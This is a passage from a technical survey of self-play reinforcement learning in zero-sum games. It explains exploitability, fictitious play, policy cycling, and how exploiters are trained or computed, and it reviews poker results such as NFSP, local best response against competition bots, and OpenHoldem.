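Use J(π1, π2) again for the first player's reward, and let π̄1 and π̄2 be the two players' average policies over the T rounds. Let u be the first player's average reward over those rounds. Facing each of the second player's policies once is the same, on average, as facing the mixture π̄2 every time. The average regrets are therefore

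first player: max J(π1', π̄2) − u

second player: u − min J(π̄1, π2').

The first player's regret compares u with the best fixed reply to π̄2. The second player earns −u, and its best fixed reply to π̄1 would have earned −min J(π̄1, π2'). Adding the two regrets cancels u:

max J(π1', π̄2) − min J(π̄1, π2') = 2 × expl(π̄).

The exploitability of the average policy equals half the sum of the two players' average regrets. If both average regrets go to zero, the average policy converges to equilibrium, whatever path the individual policies take.

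The same formula explains why averaging failed in the turn-taking game that the second player can always win. If the players play the same number of games after each update, the second player wins only half of them, while a fixed policy with the right reply to each opening move would have won them all. With wins worth +1 and losses −1, the second player's average regret is 1 and the first player's is 0, so the average policy has an exploitability of ½.

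*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows how far apart the last policy and the average policy can be. Bailey and Piliouras study gradient descent with a fixed step size in two-player zero-sum games with two actions each, such as matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is mixed. Their version keeps a running total of rewards and clips only the policy it plays, so that probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Unless play starts at the equilibrium, after some point at least one player is always using a pure policy. From then on, the last policy's exploitability in matching pennies is at least 0.5, half the maximum.

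The running totals circle the equilibrium, moving outwards by a roughly constant amount per loop, and each loop takes longer than the last. The number of loops after T updates therefore grows like √T. Each loop adds only a bounded amount of regret, because the policies change in only a few of its updates. Total regret therefore grows only in proportion to √T, so average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and the average policy converges to the exact equilibrium.

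*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extends the √T bound to a family of rock-paper-scissors games with any number of moves. Both players start from the same policy and learn in the same way, as when a policy plays against its own copy. The bound holds for sufficiently large step sizes and almost all starting points, and it again applies to the average policy.

### Fictitious play

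Fictitious play builds the average into the training procedure. George Brown proposed it in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average policy converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In a symmetric game, the procedure is:

1. Start a pool with any policy.
2. Find a best response to the average of the pool, meaning an opponent that picks one policy from the pool at random before each game.
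3. Add the best response to the pool and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the pool starts with rock. The best response is paper. Against a pool of one rock and one paper, paper is still best, because it beats rock and draws with itself. With one rock and two papers in the pool, scissors does as well as paper. If the learner switches whenever another move ties with its current one, the pool develops as follows:

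| Round | Move added | Rock / paper / scissors in the pool | Exploitability of the newest policy | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 / 1 / 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1 / 2 / 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1 / 2 / 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 / 2 / 3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 9 | Rock | 4 / 2 / 3 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 12 | Paper | 4 / 5 / 3 | 1 | 1/12 |

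The newest policy is as exploitable in round 12 as in round 1, but the average policy improves steadily because the learner keeps adding whatever the pool most lacks. Convergence can be much slower in larger games, and Rudolph and colleagues note that each round of fictitious play then requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

In a symmetric game, the exploitability of the pool's average strategy is by definition the reward that a best response earns against the pool. If the learner finds best responses, a falling training reward therefore means that the average strategy is becoming less exploitable. We can't infer the learner's own exploitability from its training reward.

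In games with several moves, one correct way to play the average policy is to save every version of the policy, draw one at random before each game and play it until the game ends. Averaging the networks' weights is not equivalent, because a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Storing hundreds of large networks is inconvenient, so neural fictitious self-play trains a second network to imitate the average.

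People who train by self-play usually deploy the last policy and discard the rest, but the regret guarantee doesn't cover the last policy. Rudolph and colleagues point out that fictitious play has no guarantee for it, and neither does counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker that minimises regret separately at each information state. A self-play run could have very low average regret and still end with a policy that an exploiter beats easily.

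### Policies that cannot mix

Unlike the other learners discussed so far, the value-based methods mentioned earlier can't represent an equilibrium that requires mixing, because they always play the action with the highest predicted reward.

In matching pennies, heads is worth y to the first player and tails is worth −y, where y measures how far the second player leans towards heads. If y is only 0.01, a value-based learner switches to playing heads every time. Near the equilibrium, the two values are almost equal, so even a small prediction error can switch the learner from one pure policy to the other. At the equilibrium, both actions are worth exactly zero. Perfect predictions would show that either action does equally well against this opponent, but not that the learner has to play each one half the time to be safe.

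Such methods often add random exploration during training, but this helps only a little. A learner that picks an action at random 10% of the time and otherwise always plays heads has x = 0.9 instead of 1. If both players learn this way, exploitability is still 0.9. More training doesn't help, because the best policy available to the learner is highly exploitable.

### Networks that forget

Neural networks add another cause of cycling. A table stores a separate response for each situation, and training changes that response only when the situation comes up. A network uses the same weights for many situations, so training on one can change its responses in others. If the policy stops meeting a certain kind of opponent, the training reward no longer corrects its response to that opponent, and the response can get worse while the network learns something else.

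Self-play makes such gaps likely. When a policy learns to beat a style of play, its copy stops using that style because the style no longer wins, so the policy gets no more practice against it. Once the defence has weakened, the old style works again, and the policy may have to relearn a reply it once knew.

Forgetting differs from the cycles described earlier in this section. In single-round rock-paper-scissors, no policy can beat all three moves, because its average rewards against rock, paper and scissors always sum to zero. A learner that starts beating one move and stops beating another therefore isn't necessarily forgetting anything. When opponents are recognisable from their play, one policy could in principle respond well to each of them. Losing one of those responses is then a failure of training, because the game doesn't force the loss.

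### Cyclic policies in an experiment with PPO

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* looked for these effects in its ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors, in which the player with the higher total wins the match. Each run trained with PPO for 12,800 matches and saved a checkpoint after each of its 100 updates. The researchers then played the checkpoints of each run against one another. If training made steady progress, every checkpoint would beat all earlier ones.

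| Training opponents | Results of matches between checkpoints |
|---|---|
| The current copy only | Each checkpoint tends to beat the one just before it, but wins and losses alternate against others |
| All earlier versions, drawn uniformly | Most checkpoints beat most earlier ones, with no clear cycle |
| The more recent half of earlier versions | Checkpoints tend to beat that half but lose to versions just older than it |
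| All earlier versions, with extra weight on recent ones | The cycle returns |
| An equilibrium mixture of earlier versions | Progress at first, but checkpoints after the 37th lose to those from the 20th to the 26th |

The policy still cycled when it trained only against a current copy of itself, even though PPO limited the size of each update and the runs included a small reward for randomness.

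The run against the recent half of earlier versions is the best evidence of forgetting, because its checkpoints lost to opponents that had been in the training pool shortly before. The run against all earlier versions suggests that these losses were avoidable, since the same kind of network beat most of its predecessors when it kept playing them.

The paper also compared whole sets of checkpoints, with each side choosing the best mixture of its own. The checkpoints from training against the current copy did at least as well as those from training against all earlier versions, even though only the first run cycled. The paper suggests that the cycling run quickly produced versions that favoured rock, paper and scissors, which can be mixed to make almost any policy. Its checkpoints could therefore form a strong mixture, even though each one was easy for some other checkpoint to beat.

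The paper also says that playing at random is an equilibrium of this game and is probably close to what the untrained network does. If so, the runs began near the equilibrium and training moved them away from it, as in matching pennies. But the researchers didn't train exploiters against the checkpoints, so they didn't measure how exploitability changed.

The evidence is also limited because the table describes a single run per method, although the researchers say it is representative of many. They estimated each win rate from 30 matches, which leaves a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the broad patterns are more reliable than any individual result. The game was also designed to be highly cyclic, so the experiment shows that PPO can cycle in self-play, but not how much this matters in games where most of the learning is about skill.

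## How is the reward against an exploiter measured?

Matches between checkpoints, like those in the rock-paper-scissors experiment, can only reveal weaknesses that another checkpoint happens to exploit. Measuring exploitability requires an opponent made specifically to exploit the agent. In small games a computer can calculate the best possible opponent, but in most large games researchers have to train one.

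### Training an exploiter

The procedure has four steps:

1. Save a checkpoint of the policy and switch off its learning. If the policy randomises, it keeps doing so with the same probabilities. Researchers often call this frozen policy the victim.
2. Make the victim part of the environment. On the victim's turn, the game software samples a move from its policy, then gives the exploiter its next decision.
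3. Train a new agent in this environment to earn as much as possible, in both seats.
4. Freeze the exploiter as well, play new games, and report its average reward over the two seats. The victim's testing reward is the same number with the sign reversed.

The victim's policy is now fixed, so the exploiter faces moves drawn with fixed odds. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that this turns the game into a single-agent task whose optimal policy is exactly a best response. The cycling that affects self-play doesn't arise, because the opponent's policy no longer changes.

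At least one best response to a fixed victim is always deterministic, so value-based methods are good exploiters even though they can't learn mixed strategies. *Beyond Reasoning* used one such method, a deep Q-network, against its Liar's Poker program. It also used a compact network, on the grounds that a fixed opponent makes the problem simpler.

### Why the result is only a lower bound

A trained exploiter can earn at most what a best response would. Its true average reward over the two seats is

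exploiter's reward = expl(π) − shortfall,

where the shortfall is the extra reward that a best response would have earned. The shortfall is never negative, although luck in the evaluation games can push the measured reward up or down. A high reward is therefore good evidence that the victim is exploitable, while a low one could mean either a safe victim or a poor exploiter.

Against the honest policy for Kuhn poker, an exploiter that learns when to fold but never discovers bluffing breaks even in both seats, so the policy looks unexploitable. But a best response wins a quarter of a chip per hand from the same policy, entirely by bluffing with a Jack.

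An exploiter can always break even by copying the victim, so we learn nothing new about the victim's exploitability from an exploiter that loses on average.

Training several different exploiters can tighten the lower bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which concerns games with up to thousands of agents, trains three exploiters against the same frozen policy, with 50,000 training games each. One uses PPO, another uses REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, and the third picks the action with the highest estimated value one step ahead. The paper reports the best of the three results, since the highest of several lower bounds is the closest to the true value. But the highest of several noisy scores may be high partly by chance, so it's safer to score the best exploiter again on new games.

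### Exact computation

If a computer can go through the whole game tree, it can find the exploiter's best moves without training by working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the exploiter's information states, it finds all the histories (full sequences of cards and moves) that the exploiter can't tell apart. It weights each one by the probability that the deal and the victim's moves lead there, then picks the action with the highest weighted reward.

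Here is the result for an exploiter in the second seat against the honest policy, which bets only with a King:

| Exploiter's card | Victim's move | Victim's possible cards | Probability | Best action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | Bet | None | 0 | – | – |
| King | Check | Queen or Jack | 1/3 | Bet | +1 |
| Queen | Bet | King | 1/6 | Fold | −1 |
| Queen | Check | Jack | 1/6 | Bet | +1 |
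| Jack | Bet | King | 1/6 | Fold | −1 |
| Jack | Check | Queen | 1/6 | Bet | +1 |

The rewards, weighted by their probabilities, add up to 1/3 of a chip, as before. A player in the first seat who checks may face a second decision, so the computer works out that second decision first.

Exact computation becomes infeasible as games grow. Timbers and colleagues note that it is feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, but not for the no-limit game (about 10¹⁶⁰) or Go (about 10¹⁷⁰). Most papers on deep reinforcement learning have used much smaller games. Rudolph and colleagues list earlier exact results, the largest of which is for a game with 24,576 information states. They argue that such games are a poor test because success depends on learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations. In a large game, a policy has to play well in a vast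 number of situations it has never visited.

Their software package, exp-a-spiel, makes exact computation practical for five larger games: the classical and abrupt versions of 3x3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, and a version of Liar's Dice in which each player rolls two five-sided dice. The trees of the four board games contain 19 to 29 billion states. The package avoids storing them by using the sequence form, which describes each player's policy by that player's own actions and is roughly 1,000 times more compact. It works in three steps:

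1. Convert the two policies into lists of numbers, x and y. Each entry stands for one sequence of a player's own actions and is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to those actions. If the matrix A holds the payoffs, with the odds of any chance events included, then the first player's average reward is xᵀAy.
2. Compute Ay, which gives the value of each of the first player's sequences against the frozen second player. Compute −Aᵀx, which does the same for the second player against the frozen first player.
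3. Work backwards through each player's information states and pick the best action at each. This gives a best response in each seat, and half the sum of their rewards is the exploitability.

The second step takes most of the time. The matrix is too large to store, so the package generates its entries as it needs them. For the board games, it splits the work among processor threads according to the 81 possible pairs of opening moves. Rudolph and colleagues put the time at roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the machine and the game. On a 24-core processor, a best-response computation took 27 seconds for either version of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 47 seconds for either version of Dark Hex. OpenSpiel's routine ran out of memory on all four games, even with 256 gigabytes. It could handle a smaller version of Liar's Dice, on which it took 527 seconds and exp-a-spiel took 0.45 seconds.

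An exact result doesn't understate the reward the best possible exploiter could get, and it doesn't depend on luck in training an exploiter, so Rudolph and colleagues could compare 7,000 training runs on one scale. However, the method requires the policy's probabilities at every information state, including those it never reaches in its own games, and fast code written for each new game.

### Searching with the victim's own policy

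For games too large for exact computation, Timbers and colleagues combine a trained exploiter with search. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, builds on information-set Monte Carlo tree search. *Student of Games* (2021) describes this technique as starting each simulation by sampling a full game state consistent with what the player knows. The search pools results over information states, so the choice of move doesn't depend on hidden information.

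ISMCTS-BR chooses a move as follows:

1. List everything the victim could be holding, and use the victim's policy to work out the probability of each possibility by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose a Kuhn poker victim always bets with a King and bets with one Jack in three. If the exploiter holds a Queen and sees a bet, the victim has a King with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4.
2. Sample one possibility from this distribution.
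3. Simulate the game from there. On the exploiter's turns, the search favours moves that have done well so far, that a neural network recommends, or that it has seldom tried. On the victim's turns, it takes a move from the frozen policy.
4. When the simulation reaches a new position, use the network's estimate of the exploiter's reward. If the game has ended, use the actual result. Add this to the statistics for the positions along the path.
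5. Repeat from the second step, then choose a move according to how often the search tried each one.

After each game, the network trains to predict the result and how strongly the search favored each move, so later searches start from better guesses. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learns in much the same way. The main difference is that AlphaZero's search assumes an opponent like itself, whereas this search plays against the victim.

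The first step is essential because, according to Timbers and colleagues, the ordinary version of the search doesn't sample hidden cards from the correct distribution, so it doesn't converge to a best response even with unlimited simulations. The step also limits the method. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that it requires enumerating every history in the information state and computing the opponent's probability of reaching each one. This is manageable when only a pair of cards is hidden, but much harder when a long series of moves is hidden. In chess and Go there is only one possible history, so the step is trivial.

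The method also needs to query the victim's action probabilities. If the victim is slow or researchers can see only its moves, they can train a model to imitate it and search with that model instead. A poor imitation weakens the exploiter, but the exploiter's reward in games against the real victim is still a valid lower bound.

### Results in poker, chess and Go

Timbers and colleagues first tried the method on victims whose exploitability they knew or could reasonably assume.

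| Victim | Game | Share of a best response's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Leduc poker | 98% |
| Random moves | Limit Texas hold'em | 90% |
| Random moves | Chess | 90% |
| Random moves | Go | 100% |
| Always raises | Limit Texas hold'em | 89% |
| Always calls | Limit Texas hold'em | 97% |
| Rough equilibrium policies | Small card and pursuit games | 95% to 100% |

The chess and Go figures are based on the assumption that a best response would win every game against random moves. The equilibrium policies came from only ten iterations of CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, so that they would still be exploitable.

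These are good results, but the exploiter still missed a tenth of the available reward against a chess player that moves at random, even though each experiment used roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips to play the games and four more to train the network. A research group with less computing power should expect larger shortfalls, especially against victims that play well.

The test on Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, shows how loose the bound can be. The exploiter won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Local best response, an older method that relies on poker knowledge, had won up to 4,020 after hand-tuning, although Timbers and colleagues tested a reconstruction of Slumbot rather than the original.

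In Go, exploiters were trained against two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned to estimate who is winning. One version, MSE, learned from the final result of each game. The other, TD25, learned partly from its own estimates 25 steps later. Exploiters won roughly 20% of games against MSE and 40% against TD25.

Both figures are below the 50% that an exploiter could have reached by running a copy of the victim. Timbers and colleagues then used a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. AlphaZero searches before each move, and it plays worse with fewer simulations. They first trained the exploiter against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. Its win rate rose to around 90%. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, that puts exploitability at 0.8 or more out of a maximum of 1. The first experiment had made AlphaZero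 look much less exploitable than it was.

### Why a strong opponent is not enough

A less compute-intensive test is to play the policy against the strongest opponent available. But strong opponents generally play to win against anyone, not to exploit one policy, so they can fail to expose large weaknesses.

Kuhn poker gives an extreme case. In the second seat, an equilibrium player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand from the honest policy, the same as it would win from another equilibrium player, while a best response would win 1/3. In the first seat, the equilibrium player loses 1/18, while a best response would win 1/6. Averaged over the two seats, the honest policy breaks even against an equilibrium player and loses 1/4 of a chip per hand to a best response.

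This happens because the honest policy never bluffs and never calls with a Queen. Neither habit lowers its average reward against an equilibrium player, whose probabilities make bluffing as good on average as not bluffing, and calling as good as folding. The habits reduce its reward only when the opponent changes its play to exploit them.

TD25, one of two versions of AlphaZero, won about 77% of its games against the other, MSE, but in the first experiment exploiters won twice as often against TD25 as against MSE. Timbers and colleagues conclude that choosing between the versions by head-to-head results could mean deploying the more vulnerable one. The general warning is sound, but the evidence that TD25 is more vulnerable is weak, because neither exploiter won as often as a copy of its opponent would have.

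### Comparing checkpoints

If exploiters earn less against a later checkpoint than against an earlier one, the later checkpoint may be less exploitable, or it may just be harder to learn against. We can't tell which from the rewards alone, because each is only a lower bound on what the best possible exploiter would earn, and the gap between the two may differ from one checkpoint to the other.

Timbers and colleagues compare two victims in Leduc poker. One always folds and has an exploitability of 1. The other came from seven iterations of CFR+ and has an exploitability of 1.01. Their exploiter took longer to learn to beat the second, so with a small training budget the second would probably have looked safer, even though it is slightly more exploitable.

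A credible comparison therefore needs several precautions:

- Every exploiter should have the same algorithm, network and training budget, and the paper should say how it counts the budget. Equal numbers of games can mean very different amounts of computation if one exploiter searches and another doesn't. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, compare learning methods at equal numbers of interactions with the real game, because those are the main cost in the applications they have in mind.
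- Each checkpoint needs several exploiters with different random seeds. The best one gives the tightest bound, and the spread shows how much depends on luck. Several self-play runs are also necessary, since a rise in exploitability in one run may not happen in the next.
- The exploiters' access to the victim should be the same throughout, and the paper should state it. An exploiter that can query action probabilities has an advantage over one that sees only moves. If the victim searches before it moves, its search settings have to stay fixed too.
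- The exploiter's own learning curve should appear beside its final reward. If the curve is still rising at the end, the budget was too small. A flat curve is more reassuring, but the exploiter may be stuck, and a curriculum or a different algorithm might get it moving again.
- The same exploiter should first face victims of known exploitability. Timbers and colleagues found such tests particularly helpful while developing their method.

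Playing every exploiter against every checkpoint is an additional check that takes little compute. If an exploiter trained against an early checkpoint gets more reward against a later checkpoint than the exploiter trained against that later checkpoint does, the estimate of the later checkpoint's exploitability was too low.

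## What has self-play in poker shown?

Poker programs beat professionals years before researchers applied deep reinforcement learning to the game. The first of these programs used self-play to solve a simplified version of poker, and later ones used neural networks trained on the full game.

A policy that trains against its current copy earns an average reward of zero throughout, so the learning studies below track how exploitability changes with the amount of training. They don't show how it changes as training reward rises, which would also require measuring reward against a fixed opponent.

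### Solving a simplified game

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet. The program Polaris beat professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, as Lisý and Bowling recount in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016). Polaris used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play in which the average policy converges to equilibrium.

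The full game was too large to solve at the time, so programmers solved an abstraction, a smaller game that groups similar hands. In no-limit poker, the abstraction also restricts players to a few bet sizes. During real play, the program finds the group that contains its hand and follows the policy for that group.

The convergence guarantee then applies only to the abstraction. Lecture slides from Swarthmore College give Polaris's exploitability in the real game as roughly a quarter of a big bet per game. The figure is second-hand, but it suggests a program could beat professionals and still lose heavily to a best response.

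Rock-paper-scissors shows how a solver can overfit to a simplified game. Suppose a programmer leaves out scissors to save computation, and the policy plays paper with probability p and rock otherwise. Exploitability in the simplified game is 1 − p, and the solver raises p towards 1 because paper can't lose without scissors. In the full game, an exploiter that plays scissors earns 2p − 1, so exploitability is the larger of 1 − p and 2p − 1.

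| Probability of paper | Reward against the starting policy | Exploitability without scissors | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Up to p = 2/3, training makes the policy less exploitable in both the simplified game and the full game. After that, exploitability in the full game rises along with training reward, while the solution of the simplified game keeps improving.

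In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) computed the first exact best responses to serious limit hold'em programs, which made it possible to look for such effects in full-size poker. The game has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, so visiting each one would take about ten years at three billion states per second. Their method goes through the much smaller tree of public events (bets and face-up cards). At each point in that tree, the exploiter may hold any of up to 1,326 hands. The victim can't see which, so its action probabilities are the same for all of them, and the program looks them up only once at each point. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

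Researchers spent ten years of processor time evaluating more than three dozen poker strategies. Earlier work on toy poker games had found that a finer abstraction, with smaller groups of hands, could lead to a more exploitable strategy. In limit hold'em, finer abstractions produced less exploitable strategies in practice, but these didn't always do better in tournaments.

Both findings come from comparing separate strategies, so they don't show whether exploitability rises during a single run. They suggest that overfitting becomes less of a problem as the simplified game gets closer to the real one. By 2015, the program Cepheus had essentially solved limit hold'em, using over 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. Self-play can therefore produce an almost unexploitable policy in a form of poker that people actually play, given a suitable algorithm and enough computing power.

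### Local best response in no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em allows bets of almost any size, which makes the game far too large for an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling therefore devised local best response, an exploiter that knows the victim's policy but looks only one action ahead. On each turn, it does the following:

1. Use the victim's policy and Bayes' rule to work out how likely the victim is to hold each hand.
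2. Run through all the possible remaining public cards to find w, the probability of winning at the showdown.
3. Value a call at w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling.
4. For each possible bet, use the victim's policy to find f, the probability that the victim folds. Recalculate w for the hands that wouldn't fold, and value the bet at f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + bet) − (1 − w) × (cost of calling + bet)].
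5. Choose the action with the highest value, or fold if no value is positive.

For example, suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is nothing to call and w is 0.4. Checking is worth 4 chips. A bet of 10 might make the victim fold half the time and lower w to 0.3 against the remaining hands. That bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 chips, so the exploiter bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, all of which used CFR to solve an abstraction. Two were versions of Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta. The others, Slumbot and Act1, had finished second and third in 2016. A fifth program, built for comparison, kept every card distinct but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything. The table gives the exploiter's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

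| Exploiter's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Program with all cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, from round 1 | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets too, from round 3 | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, from round 1 | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, from round 3 | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

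A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Each of the four competition programs would lose at least four times as much to a best response. Yet the top three programs of 2016 differed by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand in their matches against one another.

Grouping the cards seems to have caused much of this weakness. When the exploiter used only the bet sizes in Hyperborean's simplified game, it still won more than 4,700 from each version. The program with all cards had a different problem. Its solution was good in a simplified game with four actions but failed in the real one. An exact best response limited to those four actions won only 90 from it, but the exploiter won 2,403 once it could use other bet sizes.

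The same program shows how unreliable local best response can be as an exploiter. With pot-sized and all-in bets, it lost 536 to the program, although a best response with the same options would have won 90. Local best response is greedy, so it tends to bet too early. Against a player who always calls, a best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand by waiting for all the public cards before betting. Local best response won 34 when it could bet from the first round and 49 when it had to wait until the third.

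These results show that a program can do very well against its peers and still be highly exploitable. They don't show whether exploitability rose or fell during training, because Lisý and Bowling tested only finished programs. They also don't establish which program was least exploitable. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition and lost more to the exploiter, but each program's loss to the exploiter is only a lower bound on its exploitability.

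### Neural fictitious self-play

Neural networks made it possible to train on the game's own cards and bets, without a hand-built abstraction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). NFSP approximates fictitious play by saving examples of past decisions and training a network to imitate them, instead of saving every past policy.

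Each player has two networks and two memories, which work together as follows:

1. Before each hand, the player picks a network at random. With probability 0.1 it picks a Q-network, which plays the action with the highest estimated value apart from occasional random exploration. Otherwise, it picks the average-policy network.
2. All of the player's recent experience goes into the first memory. The Q-network trains on this to find a best response to the opponent, who is mostly playing an average policy too.
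3. When the Q-network is playing, its decisions also go into the second memory. The average-policy network trains to predict them.

The second memory has limited space, so it uses reservoir sampling, which gives every decision since the start of training the same chance of being kept. The average-policy network therefore imitates the whole history of best responses. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent decisions, learning diverged.

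The Q-network has to play some hands so that the second memory receives new best responses. But when the network played half the hands instead of a tenth, exploitability stopped improving too early.

In Leduc poker, NFSP reduced exploitability to 0.06 chips per hand. Fictitious play with exact calculations typically needs about 1,000 iterations to do as well.

For comparison, an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) trained in self-play learned a highly exploitable policy even with the best of 12 combinations of settings. Some exploitability was inevitable, because a DQN learns a deterministic policy and Leduc requires randomisation.

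Heinrich and Silver also trained a second network to record the DQN's average policy without letting it affect play, and that average didn't approach equilibrium either. The exploitability of an average policy equals half the sum of the players' average regrets, so unless the network recorded the average poorly, at least one player's regret must have stayed high. Heinrich and Silver attribute the failure to DQN players seeing only the narrow range of situations that their nearly deterministic policies produce. NFSP players mostly face an average policy that changes slowly, so their training data are more varied and stable.

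The NFSP result is evidence against the idea that self-play generally leaves exploitability high, but the DQN result shows that some forms of it do, even after a search for good settings. Neither result includes a training reward against a fixed opponent, so they don't directly test how exploitability changes as that reward rises.

NFSP also produced a competitive limit hold'em program. A version that always chose the average policy's most likely action lost between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the top three programs from the 2014 competition. During training, this version lost about 20 thousandths per hand to one of those programs, while the average policy itself lost about 50. But a policy that never randomises can be much easier to exploit, so these matches are a poor guide to which version was less exploitable.

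### Pools of past opponents

Past policies can also serve directly as training opponents. In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of doing this for a no-limit hold'em program that learns with a modified PPO. All runs used the same number of training samples. Their own method keeps a pool of the K past versions with the highest Elo ratings and trains the current policy against them.

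| Training opponents | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| The current policy | 1033 |
| The best past version | 1024 |
| Versions from a recent period | 931 |
| Several policies trained together | 892 |
| The K best past versions | 1597 |

The K-best program leads ordinary self-play by 564 Elo points, which predicts a win rate of about 96%. However, the program trained against recent versions and the one trained in a population both did worse than ordinary self-play, so variety among the opponents is not enough to explain the K-best program's success. Li and colleagues suggest that the two weaker methods may need more data.

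Li and colleagues also argue that simple self-play performs worse because it can't overcome strategic cycles. But Elo ratings can't represent cycles, so this comparison doesn't show whether the K-best program avoided them. It also doesn't show whether the K-best program was less exploitable than the others.

Local best response was also run against the K-best program, and it lost about 336 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 40,000 hands. The paper takes this as evidence of low exploitability but acknowledges that it doesn't prove the program flawless. The evidence is very weak, because local best response had lost even more to Lisý and Bowling's program with all cards, which turned out to be exploitable for at least 2,403 thousandths per hand.

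A small pool of stored policies may also fail to protect against exploitation as a long-run average does. Heinrich and Silver note that training against a few stored policies resembles fictitious play with too much weight on recent policies. When they gave recent policies a constant weight in exact fictitious play on Leduc, exploitability levelled off instead of continuing to fall.

Li and colleagues' results do not support any of the claims about how exploitability changes with training reward. The K-best program beat Slumbot by 111 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but their hand-written program also beat it, by 57. Slumbot was not built to exploit either program, so these wins are only weak evidence of how either would do against its worst-case opponent.

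### PPO and Q-learning in Kuhn and Leduc

In *BluffJAX*, Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) present a fast software library for games with hidden information and use it to measure the exploitability of common learning algorithms. They trained PPO and PQN, a recent form of deep Q-learning, in self-play on Kuhn and Leduc poker, with ten million samples per run and ten random seeds per experiment.

The baseline is a policy that picks its actions at random, which has an exploitability of 0.4583 in Kuhn poker and 2.3736 in Leduc poker. In Kuhn, a best response to random play earns 1/2 of a chip from the first seat and 5/12 from the second. The average is 11/24, or 0.4583, so these figures are exploitability, not NashConv.

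In Kuhn, both algorithms beat random play by a fair margin, but their exploitability tended to oscillate. Beating random play is not a demanding standard:

| Policy in Kuhn poker | Exploitability | Share of random play's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 100% |
| Honest play, which never bluffs | 0.250 | 55% |
| Best deterministic policy | 0.167 | 36% |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0% |

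The figure for the best deterministic policy follows from the rules. There are six equally likely deals, and each has a whole-number result when neither player randomises, so an exploiter's average winnings against a deterministic policy are a multiple of 1/6. An exploiter in the second seat can always win an average of at least 1/18, so against a deterministic policy it must be able to win at least 1/6.

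From the first seat, the exploiter can also win at least 1/6. It bets only with a King if the victim calls bets with a Queen, and also bluffs with a Jack if the victim folds a Queen. The best deterministic policies hold the exploiter to exactly 1/6 in both seats. A Q-learning program that always plays its highest-valued action therefore can't get its exploitability in Kuhn below 0.167, however long it trains.

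PPO can represent any mixture of actions, so it has no such limit. Reddi and colleagues attribute the oscillation to cycling, which is common in two-player zero-sum games and which self-play makes worse. Their PPO settings also appear to include no bonus for random play. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the oscillation is a general problem with training a single policy or comes from a lack of regularisation.

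Combining PPO and PQN with NFSP produced better results than using either algorithm alone in both games, though the combined versions remained some way from equilibrium in Leduc. Because the learning algorithms were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that averaging past policies helps.

The oscillation suggests that more self-play training doesn't reliably reduce exploitability, and that a later checkpoint can be more exploitable than an earlier one. It doesn't show that exploitability rises steadily with training.

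### The opposite result in Liar's Poker

In Liar's Poker, players make rising bids on how many times a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands, until all the other players challenge a bid. Solly, the program described earlier, became harder to exploit as it trained, with its exploiters' average reward falling from about 1.0 to about 0.25 per round.

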